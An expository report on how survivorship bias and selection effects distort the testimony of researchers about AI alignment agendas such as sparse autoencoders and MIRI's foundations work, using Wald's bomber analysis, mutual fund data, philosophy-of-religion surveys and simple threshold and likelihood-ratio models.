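# Survivorship bias and the testimony of researchers who abandon an alignment agenda

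## Research agendas and the people who can be asked about them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its researchers divide into research agendas, each with a shared method and a shared account of how the work would help make AI systems safe. Funders, laboratories and students looking for a first project have to choose between agendas, and they usually judge which are promising by asking people who know them well. Those people are mostly the ones working on the agenda, and people mostly work on what they believe in, so the answers tend to leave out the views of researchers who tried the agenda and gave it up.

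Work on sparse autoencoders is a convenient example of an agenda. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model processing text produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite those activations as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. The rough case for the method is that if the features match the concepts the model uses, a researcher could look for deception inside the model instead of trusting what it writes.

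The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of taste. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual catalogue, sorted a year's work up to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* allows work to be grouped by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The choice of grouping affects who counts as having left an agenda. A researcher who drops SAEs for linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations, has left the SAE agenda but is still doing interpretability.

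### Why the question goes to researchers

In much of machine learning, one could judge progress by measuring results instead of asking researchers. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* gives the example of architecture design, where a new design counts as progress if a model built on it predicts text better for the same training compute. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a comparable metric. According to the post, people argue about which bets are paying off, defer to a small group of thought leaders, and judge a finished project by how well readers receive the paper. A commenter on the post thought a metric would make things worse, because the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. If that is right, the field will keep depending on people's judgment however good its benchmarks get.

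The shortage of feedback is worse in some agendas than in others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, much of which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual research, where people cannot rely mainly on experiments or proofs. A theory about AI systems that do not exist yet cannot be decisively tested until they do, which may be years away. But even an agenda that produces many experiments can leave its main question open. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, point out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the ones an SAE finds.

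Outsiders also lack detailed knowledge of how an agenda is going. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation then based in Berkeley, acknowledged in an update to its supporters that it kept most of its work private by default (MIRI, 2020), so only insiders could say much about how that work was going. Even where papers are public, the failed attempts and hunches behind them mostly aren't. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety faced a similar problem when it set aside agendas with no public output that year and filed inactive ones under "Graveyard". It reports checking in most cases with the agendas' own people for work it might have missed.

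The careful way to ask researchers about an agenda is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people who know a subject. Instead of asking "is this promising?", an organiser asks a question that will have a clear answer, such as whether a technique will, by a given year, catch a planted fault that current techniques miss. Each expert privately gives a probability, with reasons. In many versions the experts then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organiser combines the final numbers, often by taking the median. This helps against vague wording and the influence of outspoken colleagues, but it doesn't correct for who is on the panel. If the organiser recruits only people now working on the agenda, the estimate will be precise but will leave out the views of those who abandoned it.

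### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain after a selection. In the story most often used to explain it, American commanders in 1943 wanted to add armour to the fuselage of their bombers, where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

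Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the written record and found no source for the confrontation or the order to armour the engines. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical, and they contain no advice on armour. But the reasoning is genuine. In a postscript, Casselman quotes W. Allen Wallis, a member of the same group, who recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald started from the planes that were missing.

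The memoranda themselves are more useful than the legend, because they show what it takes to correct for the missing planes. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime papers, asks how likely a plane is to survive a hit when the only damage anyone can inspect is on planes that came home. In one made-up example 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Suppose enemy fire accounts for every loss, and each hit leaves a plane the same chance q of flying on. Then every plane that returns with two hits stands for 1/q² planes that were on course to take two, the rest having gone down. Write a₀ for the share of all 400 planes that returned without a hit, a₁ for the share that returned with one, and so on. Scaled up in this way, the groups with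 at least one hit must add up to the share of planes that met any fire:

a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ + a₅/q⁵ = 1 − a₀

With the example's figures this becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and q comes out at about 0.85. A hit brings a plane down roughly 15% of the time.

In a later memorandum, Wald does the same for separate parts of the aircraft, again with hypothetical data. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area but take 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and takes 38.6% of the hits. Wald divides each part's observed share of hits by the share expected from its area, then multiplies by the overall survival rate, again 0.85. This gives a plane a 95% chance of surviving a hit to the fuselage and a 61% chance of surviving a hit to an engine.

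This calculation depends on how hits are distributed across planes before any are lost, which cannot be learned from the surviving planes alone. Wald assumed that hits fall in proportion to area. Without some such assumption, returning planes with untouched engines are equally consistent with the enemy never hitting engines and with every plane hit there going down. Similarly, if an agenda's current researchers are all optimistic, the work may give nobody cause for doubt, or everyone who came to doubt it may have left. Questioning the optimists more closely will not settle which explanation is right, but former researchers, unlike the lost planes, can still be consulted.

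Researchers in finance have measured survivorship bias, because the records of failed mutual funds still exist. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) observed that many commercial databases list only the funds now in operation, and that funds that disappear tend to have done badly. They estimated the effect by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged into others. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) studied all 2,071 known diversified American equity funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. The closed funds had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Leaving them out overstated average performance by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and by about 1 percentage point a year in samples longer than 15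 years.

Carhart and colleagues prove that if a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the annual error would be the same however long the sample. The evidence suggests that the error grows with time because funds close after a poor run of several years. Returns from early in a long sample therefore come from funds that have passed this multi-year test several times, while returns from the final year come from funds that have passed it only once. If researchers likewise quit after a few discouraging years rather than one, the staff of an old agenda will be more heavily filtered than the staff of a young one.

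The reason a fund closed also matters. Liquidated funds had trailed others with the same investment objective by 0.45% a month, while merged funds had trailed by only 0.19%. Another 36 funds disappeared for unknown reasons or because the manager of the database dropped them, and these had slightly outperformed, by 0.03%. An analyst who treats every closure as a failure would misclassify those 36 funds.

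### Two cases and four kinds of exit

In this report, a stayer is a researcher who still works mainly on an agenda when asked about it. A leaver once worked mainly on it and no longer does, whether or not they left the organisation or the field. Two departures are documented well enough to study closely.

In 2020 MIRI announced that the research it began in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that people could align had "largely failed". Its executive director, Nate Soares, meant that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work.

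In 2025 Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that the team was putting less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They added that they did not think SAEs were useless and could imagine returning to them.

"Left the agenda" can describe at least four different events.

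- A person changes topic. They may keep the same employer and the same desk, and often nobody announces anything, so an outsider can easily miss it.
- A team deprioritizes, which means that it decides to put less effort into an agenda without declaring it worthless. The decision is collective. Eight people signed the Google DeepMind post, and a reader cannot tell from the signatures whether all eight would have made the same choice alone.
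- An organisation ends a programme. Researchers on it become leavers whether or not they have lost faith, so the closure is evidence about what the managers or funders thought and only weak evidence about what the researchers did.
- A person leaves the field, giving up alignment work altogether. The cause may have nothing to do with the particular agenda, and the person may still think it the best one going.

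A single decision to abandon an agenda can lead to several kinds of departure. After MIRI's announcement, its research leaders began looking for other approaches, some staff left the institute, some moved to different experiments, and a few stayed to try to rescue the 2017 work.

Someone who leaves one agenda often stays with another. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Neel Nanda, who co-signed the Google DeepMind post, as one of the researchers in that area. The entry covers work that applies lightweight tools such as probes to concrete safety problems. If interviewed, Nanda would be a leaver on the topic of SAEs and quite possibly a stayer on the topic of probes.

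### What "I no longer work on it" can mean

Readers can't tell from the kind of exit alone what a researcher thinks of the agenda they left. Someone who says "I no longer work on it" could hold any of at least five judgments about it.

1. It cannot work. The idea has a flaw that no amount of skill or money will repair. If this is true, nobody should be working on the agenda in the hope that it succeeds.
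2. It cannot work in time. The idea may be sound, but powerful AI will arrive before the research is done. Someone who expects powerful AI decades later could accept every technical claim the leaver makes and still reasonably stay. Slow progress against a deadline was part of MIRI's reasoning.
3. It did not work for us. The attempt failed, and the fault may lie with the people who made it. Soares wrote that he could not tell whether MIRI's project had failed through poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory, which leaves this judgment and "it cannot work" both open.
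4. Something else is better. This one is a comparison, and it can become true without any bad news about the agenda, simply because a rival improves.
5. It does not suit me. The work calls for mathematics the person does not enjoy, or the job is in the wrong city. Such a leaver may have no opinion on the agenda's prospects that differs from a stayer's.

People can have several of these reasons for abandoning an agenda at once, and they may not know which one moved them. The kind of exit narrows down the reasons a little. Someone who deprioritizes an agenda is, by definition, not calling it worthless, so the natural first guess is that they think something else is better. A resignation from the field is consistent with any of the five reasons.

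It helps to ask researchers who have left an agenda whether they would like someone else to take it up. Those who think it cannot work should say no, while those who think only that their own attempt failed should say yes and be able to explain what the next team should do differently. For those who left because they thought something else was better, the answer is less definite and depends on whether the newcomer could do the other thing just as well. Smith and colleagues volunteered that they still considered future SAE work valuable, provided that it concentrated on understanding and fixing the method's limitations.

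## How staying in an agenda selects for belief in it

An agenda can end up full of optimists even if nobody involved is dishonest or prone to wishful thinking. It is enough for researchers to make ordinary errors when they estimate its prospects, and for those with low estimates to leave.

### The threshold model

Suppose an agenda has some true chance of success, θ. A group of researchers join it, and after a year or two of work each has an estimate of θ. Luck affects these estimates. One researcher happened to start with an experiment that worked, and another lost most of the year to a bug. The estimates therefore scatter around θ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of them lie within σ of θ. Each researcher stays if their estimate is above a threshold c, which can be thought of as the chance of success below which their next-best option looks more attractive.

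Let α = (c − θ)/σ, which is the distance from the truth to the threshold in units of σ. Write φ(α) for the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at α, and Φ(α) for the share of the curve to the left of α. A share Φ(α) of the entrants leave, a share 1 − Φ(α) stay, and the average estimates in the two groups are

stayers' mean = θ + σφ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

leavers' mean = θ − σφ(α)/Φ(α)

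The fraction in the stayers' formula is the average value of z to the right of α on the standard curve. Summing these values, each weighted by the height φ(z), gives φ(α), because the slope of the curve at z is −zφ(z). Dividing by the share of people in that part turns the sum into an average, and multiplying by σ converts it back into percentage points. The leavers' formula follows because the entrants average θ overall, so the errors of the two groups must cancel. Since φ and Φ are always positive, the stayers average more than θ and the leavers average less.

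Suppose θ is 20%, σ is 10 percentage points and c is 15%. Then α = −0.5, φ(α) = 0.352 and Φ(α) = 0.309. About 69% of the entrants stay, and they put the chance of success at 25% on average. The 31% who leave put it at 9%. In the model, both groups had equally good evidence and made errors of the same typical size, but someone who interviewed them might conclude that they had seen different evidence or that one side was being unreasonable.

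If c rises to 25%, perhaps because a rival agenda has started hiring, only 31% stay. They average 31%, while the leavers average 15%. The agenda is as good as before, but the people still working on it are more enthusiastic. The table gives two more cases.

| True chance θ | Threshold c | Spread σ | Share who stay | Stayers' average | Leavers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 10 points | 69% | 25% | 9% |
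| 20% | 25% | 10 points | 31% | 31% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 10 points | 31% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 84% | 21% | 12% |

With the threshold at 15%, halving the true chance from 20% to 10% lowers the stayers' average estimate by only about four points but more than halves the number of people who stay. So an outsider may learn more from how many researchers have left than from what the remaining ones think. But the outsider needs some idea of the threshold, because raising it to 25% while the true chance stays at 20% reduces the number of stayers by just as much.

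The case with σ at 5 points represents an agenda where experiments give quick and clear feedback, so researchers make smaller errors and the stayers are hardly biased. Selection biases stayers more, and outsiders depend most on insiders' opinions, where feedback is poor, as in the conceptual research that Carlsmith describes.

The obvious remedy is to ask everyone who ever joined and weight each camp by its size. In the first case, 69% of the entrants average 25% and 31% average 9%, which gives 20% overall. An interviewer who took the midpoint of the two camps' averages instead would get 17% in the first case and 23% in the second.

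Pooling the estimates of those who stay and those who leave recovers θ only if the entrants were unbiased. Suppose they overrated the agenda by 10 points on average, so their estimates centre on 30% when the truth is 20%. With the threshold at 15%, 93% of them stay, with an average estimate of 31%, and the few who leave average 11%. The pooled average is 30%, still 10 points too high, and the low turnover would make the agenda look more promising than it is.

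### Where the model is too simple

The model gives everyone the same threshold for leaving. In practice, a researcher with a secure job would need more convincing to leave than one with three other offers, so staying is weak evidence of what a researcher's estimate is unless we know their alternatives.

It also assumes that people leave only because their estimates are low. Suppose a fifth of the entrants leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job, and the rest follow the threshold rule. The stayers still average 25%, but the leavers' average rises from 9% to 14% because the group now includes some people with high estimates. Unrelated departures therefore make leavers look less pessimistic without making stayers more reliable.

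A more serious problem is that researchers' errors may not be independent. If everyone working on an agenda became optimistic because of the same striking early result, they will all err in the same direction. Asking more people, including those who left, will not cancel out these errors.

The bell curve is also a simplification. It puts about 2% of the estimates below zero in the first case and about 16% below zero when θ is 10%, though a chance of success can't be negative. The model has people decide once, whereas real researchers can reconsider every year. It is therefore a better guide to the direction and rough size of the bias than to its exact value. Because nobody knows θ, σ or c for a real agenda, we can't calculate its true chance of success from a poll of its staff.

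### Believing before joining

People tend to join an agenda because they already find it promising. This bias, called entry selection, is the one that pooling cannot remove. Philosophers of religion are a well-measured example. In the PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, published by Bourget and Chalmers in 2014, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of the other respondents. Only 47 respondents were specialists, but *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists two larger samples with the same pattern. Theists made up 73.1% of specialists and 23.9% of others in the first sample, and 60.5% and 15% in the second.

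Many theist philosophers of religion seem to have believed first and specialised afterwards. De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion, 61% of them theists, how they had come to the subject. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, 33% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions, and only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. This matters because a theist might argue that the people who have studied the arguments most closely find them convincing.

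De Cruz also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to non-belief, and 13 had gone the other way. Of the 33 who were atheists or agnostics when she asked, 12 were former believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists were former atheists or agnostics. De Cruz attributes this difference to who enters the subject. It attracts people who find religion important, and they are more likely to have had a religious background, whereas lifelong atheists tend not to be interested.

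The 17 and the 13 have to be read against how many people began on each side, because a larger group has more members to lose. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objected that most of the respondents were theists. The counts alone therefore don't show that studying philosophy of religion tends to turn people into atheists. De Cruz's figures allow a rough correction. Of the 118 respondents who were theists, atheists or agnostics, 86 began as believers, and 12 of those (14%) had stopped believing. The other 32 began as non-believers, and 11 of those (34%) had come to believe, so non-believers were more likely to change sides.

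This correction treats everyone else as never having wavered, but about a fifth of the respondents described complicated histories. Reanalysing the data also cannot recover people who had left the field, because all 139 respondents were philosophers of religion when De Cruz surveyed them. Someone who lost their faith in graduate school and switched to philosophy of language would not be among them, so the 14% may well be too low. The respondents who lost their belief often did so as undergraduates, before they could have specialised in anything.

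Measuring entry selection in an alignment agenda would require knowing what researchers thought of the agenda before they joined, counting changes of mind separately for initial enthusiasts and initial sceptics, and including the people who have since left.

De Cruz doesn't think self-selection alone should make a philosopher less confident. She relies on the philosopher Vavova's principle that people who learn what influenced a belief have to revise it only if what they learned gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A Christian upbringing that got someone interested in the subject is not such a reason, unless Christians are worse at philosophy. This seems right, and a researcher who took up SAEs because she already liked the idea can still have excellent reasons for liking it. But an outsider who judges a view by how many experts hold it can't treat the 72.3% as the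 verdict of people who examined the question with open minds, because many of them held the view before they examined it.

De Cruz worries more about the views that specialists never consider. Because most of them come from a Christian or post-Christian background, they treat Christian theism and scientific naturalism as the default options and leave most other religious positions unexplored. Researchers who join an agenda because they already like it may likewise never have looked hard at the alternatives. They could be well informed about whether the agenda can work and still have a close to worthless opinion on whether something else is better.

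### Evaporative cooling

In the threshold model, nobody changes their mind after deciding to stay. The average estimate rises only because people with low estimates have left. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a further effect, in which departures change the beliefs of the people who remain.

Yudkowsky wanted to explain reports that cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. He pointed out that the first members to leave are probably the relatively sceptical ones, who had been restraining the rest. The discussion is then between extreme and slightly less extreme believers, and the group's idea of a moderate position shifts. The usual explanation had been cognitive dissonance, in which each member becomes more fanatical because people who have given away their property cannot bear to admit that they were wrong. Yudkowsky called his explanation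 evaporative cooling, after a technique for cooling trapped atoms in which the fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, leaving the rest colder on average.

In the first worked case, a doubtful stayer whose estimate is 16% begins four points below the average of her colleagues. Once the leavers have gone, the average is 25% and she is nine points below it. If she then moves halfway towards her colleagues, as would be natural for the gloomiest person in the group, her estimate rises to about 20%. It would then take a much larger disappointment to push her under the 15% threshold than it would have when her estimate was 16%.

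If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the average doesn't change. It rises only if the remaining researchers also hear more arguments for the agenda than against it, which Yudkowsky thinks happens when the moderates have left. If this adds another 5 points to the stayers' average, bringing it to 30%, pooling their estimates with the leavers' gives 23% instead of 20%, even though the entrants were unbiased. Anyone who plans to pool estimates should therefore try to get ones made before the departures.

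It is hard to say how often this happens, because Yudkowsky's evidence is a handful of anecdotes. After the Objectivist movement learned of Ayn Rand's affair with Nathaniel Branden, many members followed Branden, and the institute that kept to Rand's line is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. On a mailing list Yudkowsky used to read, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians quit, and the list's politics shifted left. Nobody measured individual members' beliefs before and after in either case, so the departures could account for the whole shift.

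Later work disputes his third example, which comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter about a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. According to the book, the group held its beliefs more firmly than ever after the saucers failed to appear. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, reports that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. If Kelly is right, the best-known example of a group growing more fervent after a refutation is false. The idea that doubters leave first doesn't depend on this example, but it would have one fewer case to explain.

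A group of like-minded people isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, either. Yudkowsky himself brings up Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its members share a technical language and stop trying to be intelligible to outsiders. A commenter on the post concluded that excluding dissenters speeds up a group's work whether or not it is working on the right thing.

### When output decides who stays

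In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that whether researchers stay in an agenda depends more on whether they have something tangible to show than on how promising they find it. Wentworth, a theorist, believes that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the problems that stand between humanity and survival. He compares this to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

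Wentworth illustrates this with two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone could have tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had no output. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but that is harder to measure than whether he has results.

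This changes what one can infer from testimony. Suppose output alone decides who stays, and its correlation with the error in a researcher's estimate is ρ. The stayers' average estimate then exceeds θ by only ρ times as much as in the threshold model. With θ at 20%, σ at 10 points, 69% staying and ρ at 0.5, the stayers average 22.5% and the leavers 14%. If ρ is zero, both groups average 20%, so selection does not bias the stayers' testimony. Bob, however, rates his agenda more highly because he has results, so ρ is presumably well above zero.

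The problem is worse for comparisons between agendas. In the threshold model, a shrinking staff is a sign that an agenda is in trouble. If Wentworth is right, an agenda may lose researchers only because it is hard to produce papers in, and another may be crowded only because it is easy. He grants that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, but argues that researchers would accumulate there either way.

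Employers can also filter researchers by belief. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds a view that someone could loosely interpret as permitting it. The company adopts the second view and then has jobs for people who share it. This can shift the field's average opinion without any researcher changing their mind.

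Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He adds that newcomers avoid hard problems almost by reflex, and afterwards find a reason why the easier version was worth doing. He admits that he is speculating about people's thinking and that the researchers concerned would call him unfair.

He offers no data for any of this, and he assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. Some commenters on the post did recognise the pressure. One had repeatedly spent months on the hard problems, isolated and without funding, and had burned out every time. Another had stopped chasing papers and was happier for it, but said that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed the change.

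The objections are at least as substantial. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Wentworth was far too confident that ELK was too hard for Alice and that Bob's work on debate led nowhere. Theoretical objections have not ruled out either approach, and people often stop at the first apparent hurdle and declare a problem hopeless. If the commenter is right, Alice gave up too soon, and we can infer little about ELK from her departure.

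Another commenter guessed that alignment researchers have historically lost as much by persisting for years with irrelevant or doomed approaches as by picking easy problems. As evidence, the commenter said that many of the agendas of 2018's leading researchers had not seen much progress. If people can persist that long with little to show for it, the output filter must be weaker than Wentworth supposes.

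Leo Gao questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which work is superficial. For years, experts in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, a position that has become steadily harder to defend. Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, since every field produces a lot of bad work. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the Kaplan paper on scaling laws when it came out, though Gao now counts it among the most important papers. The two ended up closer to agreement, with Wentworth exempting interpretability from most of his criticism and saying that it could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time.

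Three later reviewers of the post were similarly divided. The harshest of those who wrote at length argued that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems, and that most of the post is a complaint that other researchers don't share his taste. Another, in a shorter review, dismissed the post as armchair psychology about opponents. The third found many parts insightful, including the account of people flinching from hard problems, but doubted that good research has to aim directly at solving one big problem.

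Wentworth attributes the large number of Bobs to recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he thinks brings in undergraduates without the technical background to tackle the hard problems. A commenter speaking for MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its participants in the last four or so rounds had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. These figures weaken his explanation for the number of Bobs, but they don't contradict the story of Alice and Bob itself.

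### The stayers' reply

People who stay in an agenda can reasonably answer most of this by saying that they stay because they know more. The threshold model treats any difference between a researcher's rating of her agenda and θ as an error, but she may rate it highly because she has seen unpublished results or is unusually good at the work.

The second possibility is that the chance of success depends on who is doing the research, in which case there is no single θ. A leaver who estimates 9% and a stayer who estimates 25% may each be right about people like themselves. The stayers' average would then be the right figure for a funder deciding whether to support the present team, but the wrong one for a student who doesn't yet know which group she belongs to. Wentworth believes such differences exist, and says that physicists tend to see ways into problems where others see none. One commenter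 asked whether anyone had checked that physicists actually make progress on these problems, or whether they just spend longer on them.

The philosophers of religion could make the same defence. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the PhilPapers results, argues that if any group counts as experts on the existence of God, it is the specialists and not philosophers at large. There is some evidence that specialising does more than attract believers. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* quotes De Cruz on an earlier survey. She at first thought her data showed mainly that theists rate theist arguments highly and atheists rate atheist ones highly, but a finer analysis persuaded her that specialising in philosophy of religion also affected how people assessed many of the arguments. This could be because specialists understand the arguments better or because they have picked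 up their colleagues' habits, and the ratings alone can't separate the two explanations.

Who stays in a research agenda gives some evidence of its quality, because skilled researchers should be more likely than others to stay in a good agenda and to leave a bad one. Suppose the skilled researchers' estimates have a spread of 5 points, everyone else's have a spread of 10, and the threshold for staying is 15% for both groups. If the true chance is 20%, then 84% of the skilled researchers stay, compared with 69% of the others. If it is 10%, only 16% of the skilled researchers stay, compared with 31% of the others. The optimism of those who remain therefore deserves more weight when the most capable people are the most likely to stay than when they are the first to leave.

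However, skilled researchers usually have better alternatives. If their threshold is 25% because other teams want to hire them, 84% of them will leave an agenda whose true chance is 20%. The same share would leave an agenda whose true chance is 10% if their threshold were 15%. So the comparison is informative only between researchers who had similar options when they decided.

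## What a single departure shows

How far one researcher's departure should lower an outsider's opinion of an agenda depends on how much more often people leave poor agendas than promising ones. This comparison is a likelihood ratio:

P(leave | poor agenda) / P(leave | promising agenda)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a researcher leaves in a given year if the agenda is poor, divided by the same probability if it is promising. If the ratio is 1, researchers leave both kinds of agenda equally often, and a departure is no evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more a departure counts against the agenda.

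Suppose 30% of researchers leave a poor agenda each year and 15% leave a promising one, a ratio of 2. An outsider starts out 30% confident that the agenda is promising, or at odds of 3 to 7. A departure halves those odds to 3 to 14, which lowers the outsider's confidence to about 18%. If the researcher stays, the odds are multiplied by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, because 85% of researchers stay in a promising agenda and 70% stay in a poor one. This raises the outsider's confidence only to about 34%. It takes between three and four people staying for a year to offset one departure.

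In this example, a departure changes the outsider's estimate more than a decision to stay does because departures are rarer. This would be true even if leavers had no better judgment than stayers. The outsider should have expected this researcher to leave with a probability of 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.30, or 25.5%. The estimate therefore had a 25.5% chance of dropping to 18% and a 74.5% chance of rising to 34%, and the average weighted by those chances is the original 30%. If the outsider had expected the estimate to rise or fall on average, they should have changed it already.

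Each of five independent departures halves the odds that the agenda is promising, which leaves a probability of about 1%. That figure is right only if the outsider picked the five people before knowing what they would do. If five people left out of a staff of 20, the 15 who stayed also count, and they raise the figure to about 20%. If five left out of 33, the exit rate is almost exactly that of a promising agenda, and the outsider's confidence should rise to about 75%. The five farewell posts look the same in all these cases, so anyone counting them also needs to find out how many people were working on the agenda.

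The exit rates here are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, since someone would first have to establish which past agendas were promising.

### Departures with a shared cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each person decides independently. But people on the same agenda read the same papers, so one disappointing result can persuade several of them to leave. Suppose such a result has a 30% chance of appearing in a given year if the agenda is poor and a 15% chance if it is promising, and everyone leaves when it appears. Five departures then have a combined ratio of 2, the same as one departure, so the outsider should stop at 18%.

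More realistically, each researcher also makes up their own mind about the result. Suppose each has a 90% chance of leaving after reading it if the agenda is poor and an 85% chance if it is promising. The ratio for five departures is then 2 × (0.90/0.85)⁵, or about 2.7, and the outsider's confidence falls to about 14%. Together, the five departures provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

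An outsider who can read the disappointing result should judge it directly. The departures then add only evidence of how the five researchers interpreted it, which in this example has a ratio of about 1.3. Treating the five resignations as further evidence of the result itself would count that result several times.

The eight people who signed Google DeepMind's post on SAEs were on one team and had seen the same experiments, so their decision is closer to one independent departure than to eight. Five people who left different employers in different years, each citing different evidence, would be much closer to five independent departures.

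### What it costs to leave

A researcher who doubts an agenda may stay because leaving could harm their career. In 2025 Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty" in *Nature*. The further new work departed from its author's earlier research, the less impact it had. According to Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Hill's team also found that researchers who moved to another community had less success getting published. The evidence supported the explanation that their expertise, reputation and contacts were tied to the community they had left.

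*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, praises the data but criticizes the paper for not exploring the benefits of pivoting enough. It also questions basing the analysis on journals instead of fields, and suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. If work in a new area takes longer to earn recognition, for example, counting citations too early would exaggerate the loss.

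Xiang and colleagues looked for a penalty for changing subject among people who had little expertise or reputation to lose. They examined all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023, and used the text of published abstracts to estimate how far each applicant's previous subject was from the one they wanted to study. About 38.5% of the applicants were changing subject. After adjusting for grades, test scores, demographics and the selectivity of the programme, they found that an average-sized change was associated with a 0.80-percentage-point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15.0%. Students who enrolled after such a change graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time, and did not have more publications or citations to compensate.

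The admissions penalty is modest, about the same as having a grade average 0.06 points lower. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but that estimate was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier work that is more relevant to researchers who have doubts. In that work, scientists tended to avoid large changes of topic even when funders offered them substantial grants to make one.

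Specialists also have something to lose by broadening their work. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialization was associated with 25.7% more citations per paper. The benefit shrank as careers went on but never became a disadvantage, so junior researchers have the most to lose in citations.

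*Become a better you* (2021) points the other way. It compared scientists' later papers with their early ones and found that those who had changed direction more had gained more citations per paper. But such a comparison can include only people who kept publishing after the change. It leaves out anyone whose move ended their career, and this survivorship bias favours leaving.

Most moves between alignment agendas are smaller changes than the ones in these studies. A researcher who drops SAEs for linear probes still works with a model's activations and probably loses little. Leaving a theory that nobody else uses, after years of work on it, would mean losing much more.

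The threshold model shows how the difficulty of leaving affects the evidence, because the threshold is lower when it is harder to leave. Suppose the true chance of success is 20% for a promising agenda and 10% for a poor one, estimates are spread by 10 points around the truth, and the outsider again starts at 30%.

| Researchers leave if their estimate is below | Share who leave a promising agenda | Share who leave a poor agenda | Outsider's confidence after one departure | Outsider's confidence after one stay |
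|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 31% | 69% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% | 12% | 42% |
| 5% | 7% | 31% | 8% | 37% |

As leaving becomes harder, only researchers with very low estimates of the agenda's promise go, and such estimates are much more common when the agenda is poor. Each departure is therefore stronger evidence against the agenda. Since most people stay whether the agenda is good or bad, staying is weaker evidence in its favor. A professor who closes down her laboratory's main line of work gives an outsider better evidence than a student who changes topic between two short projects.

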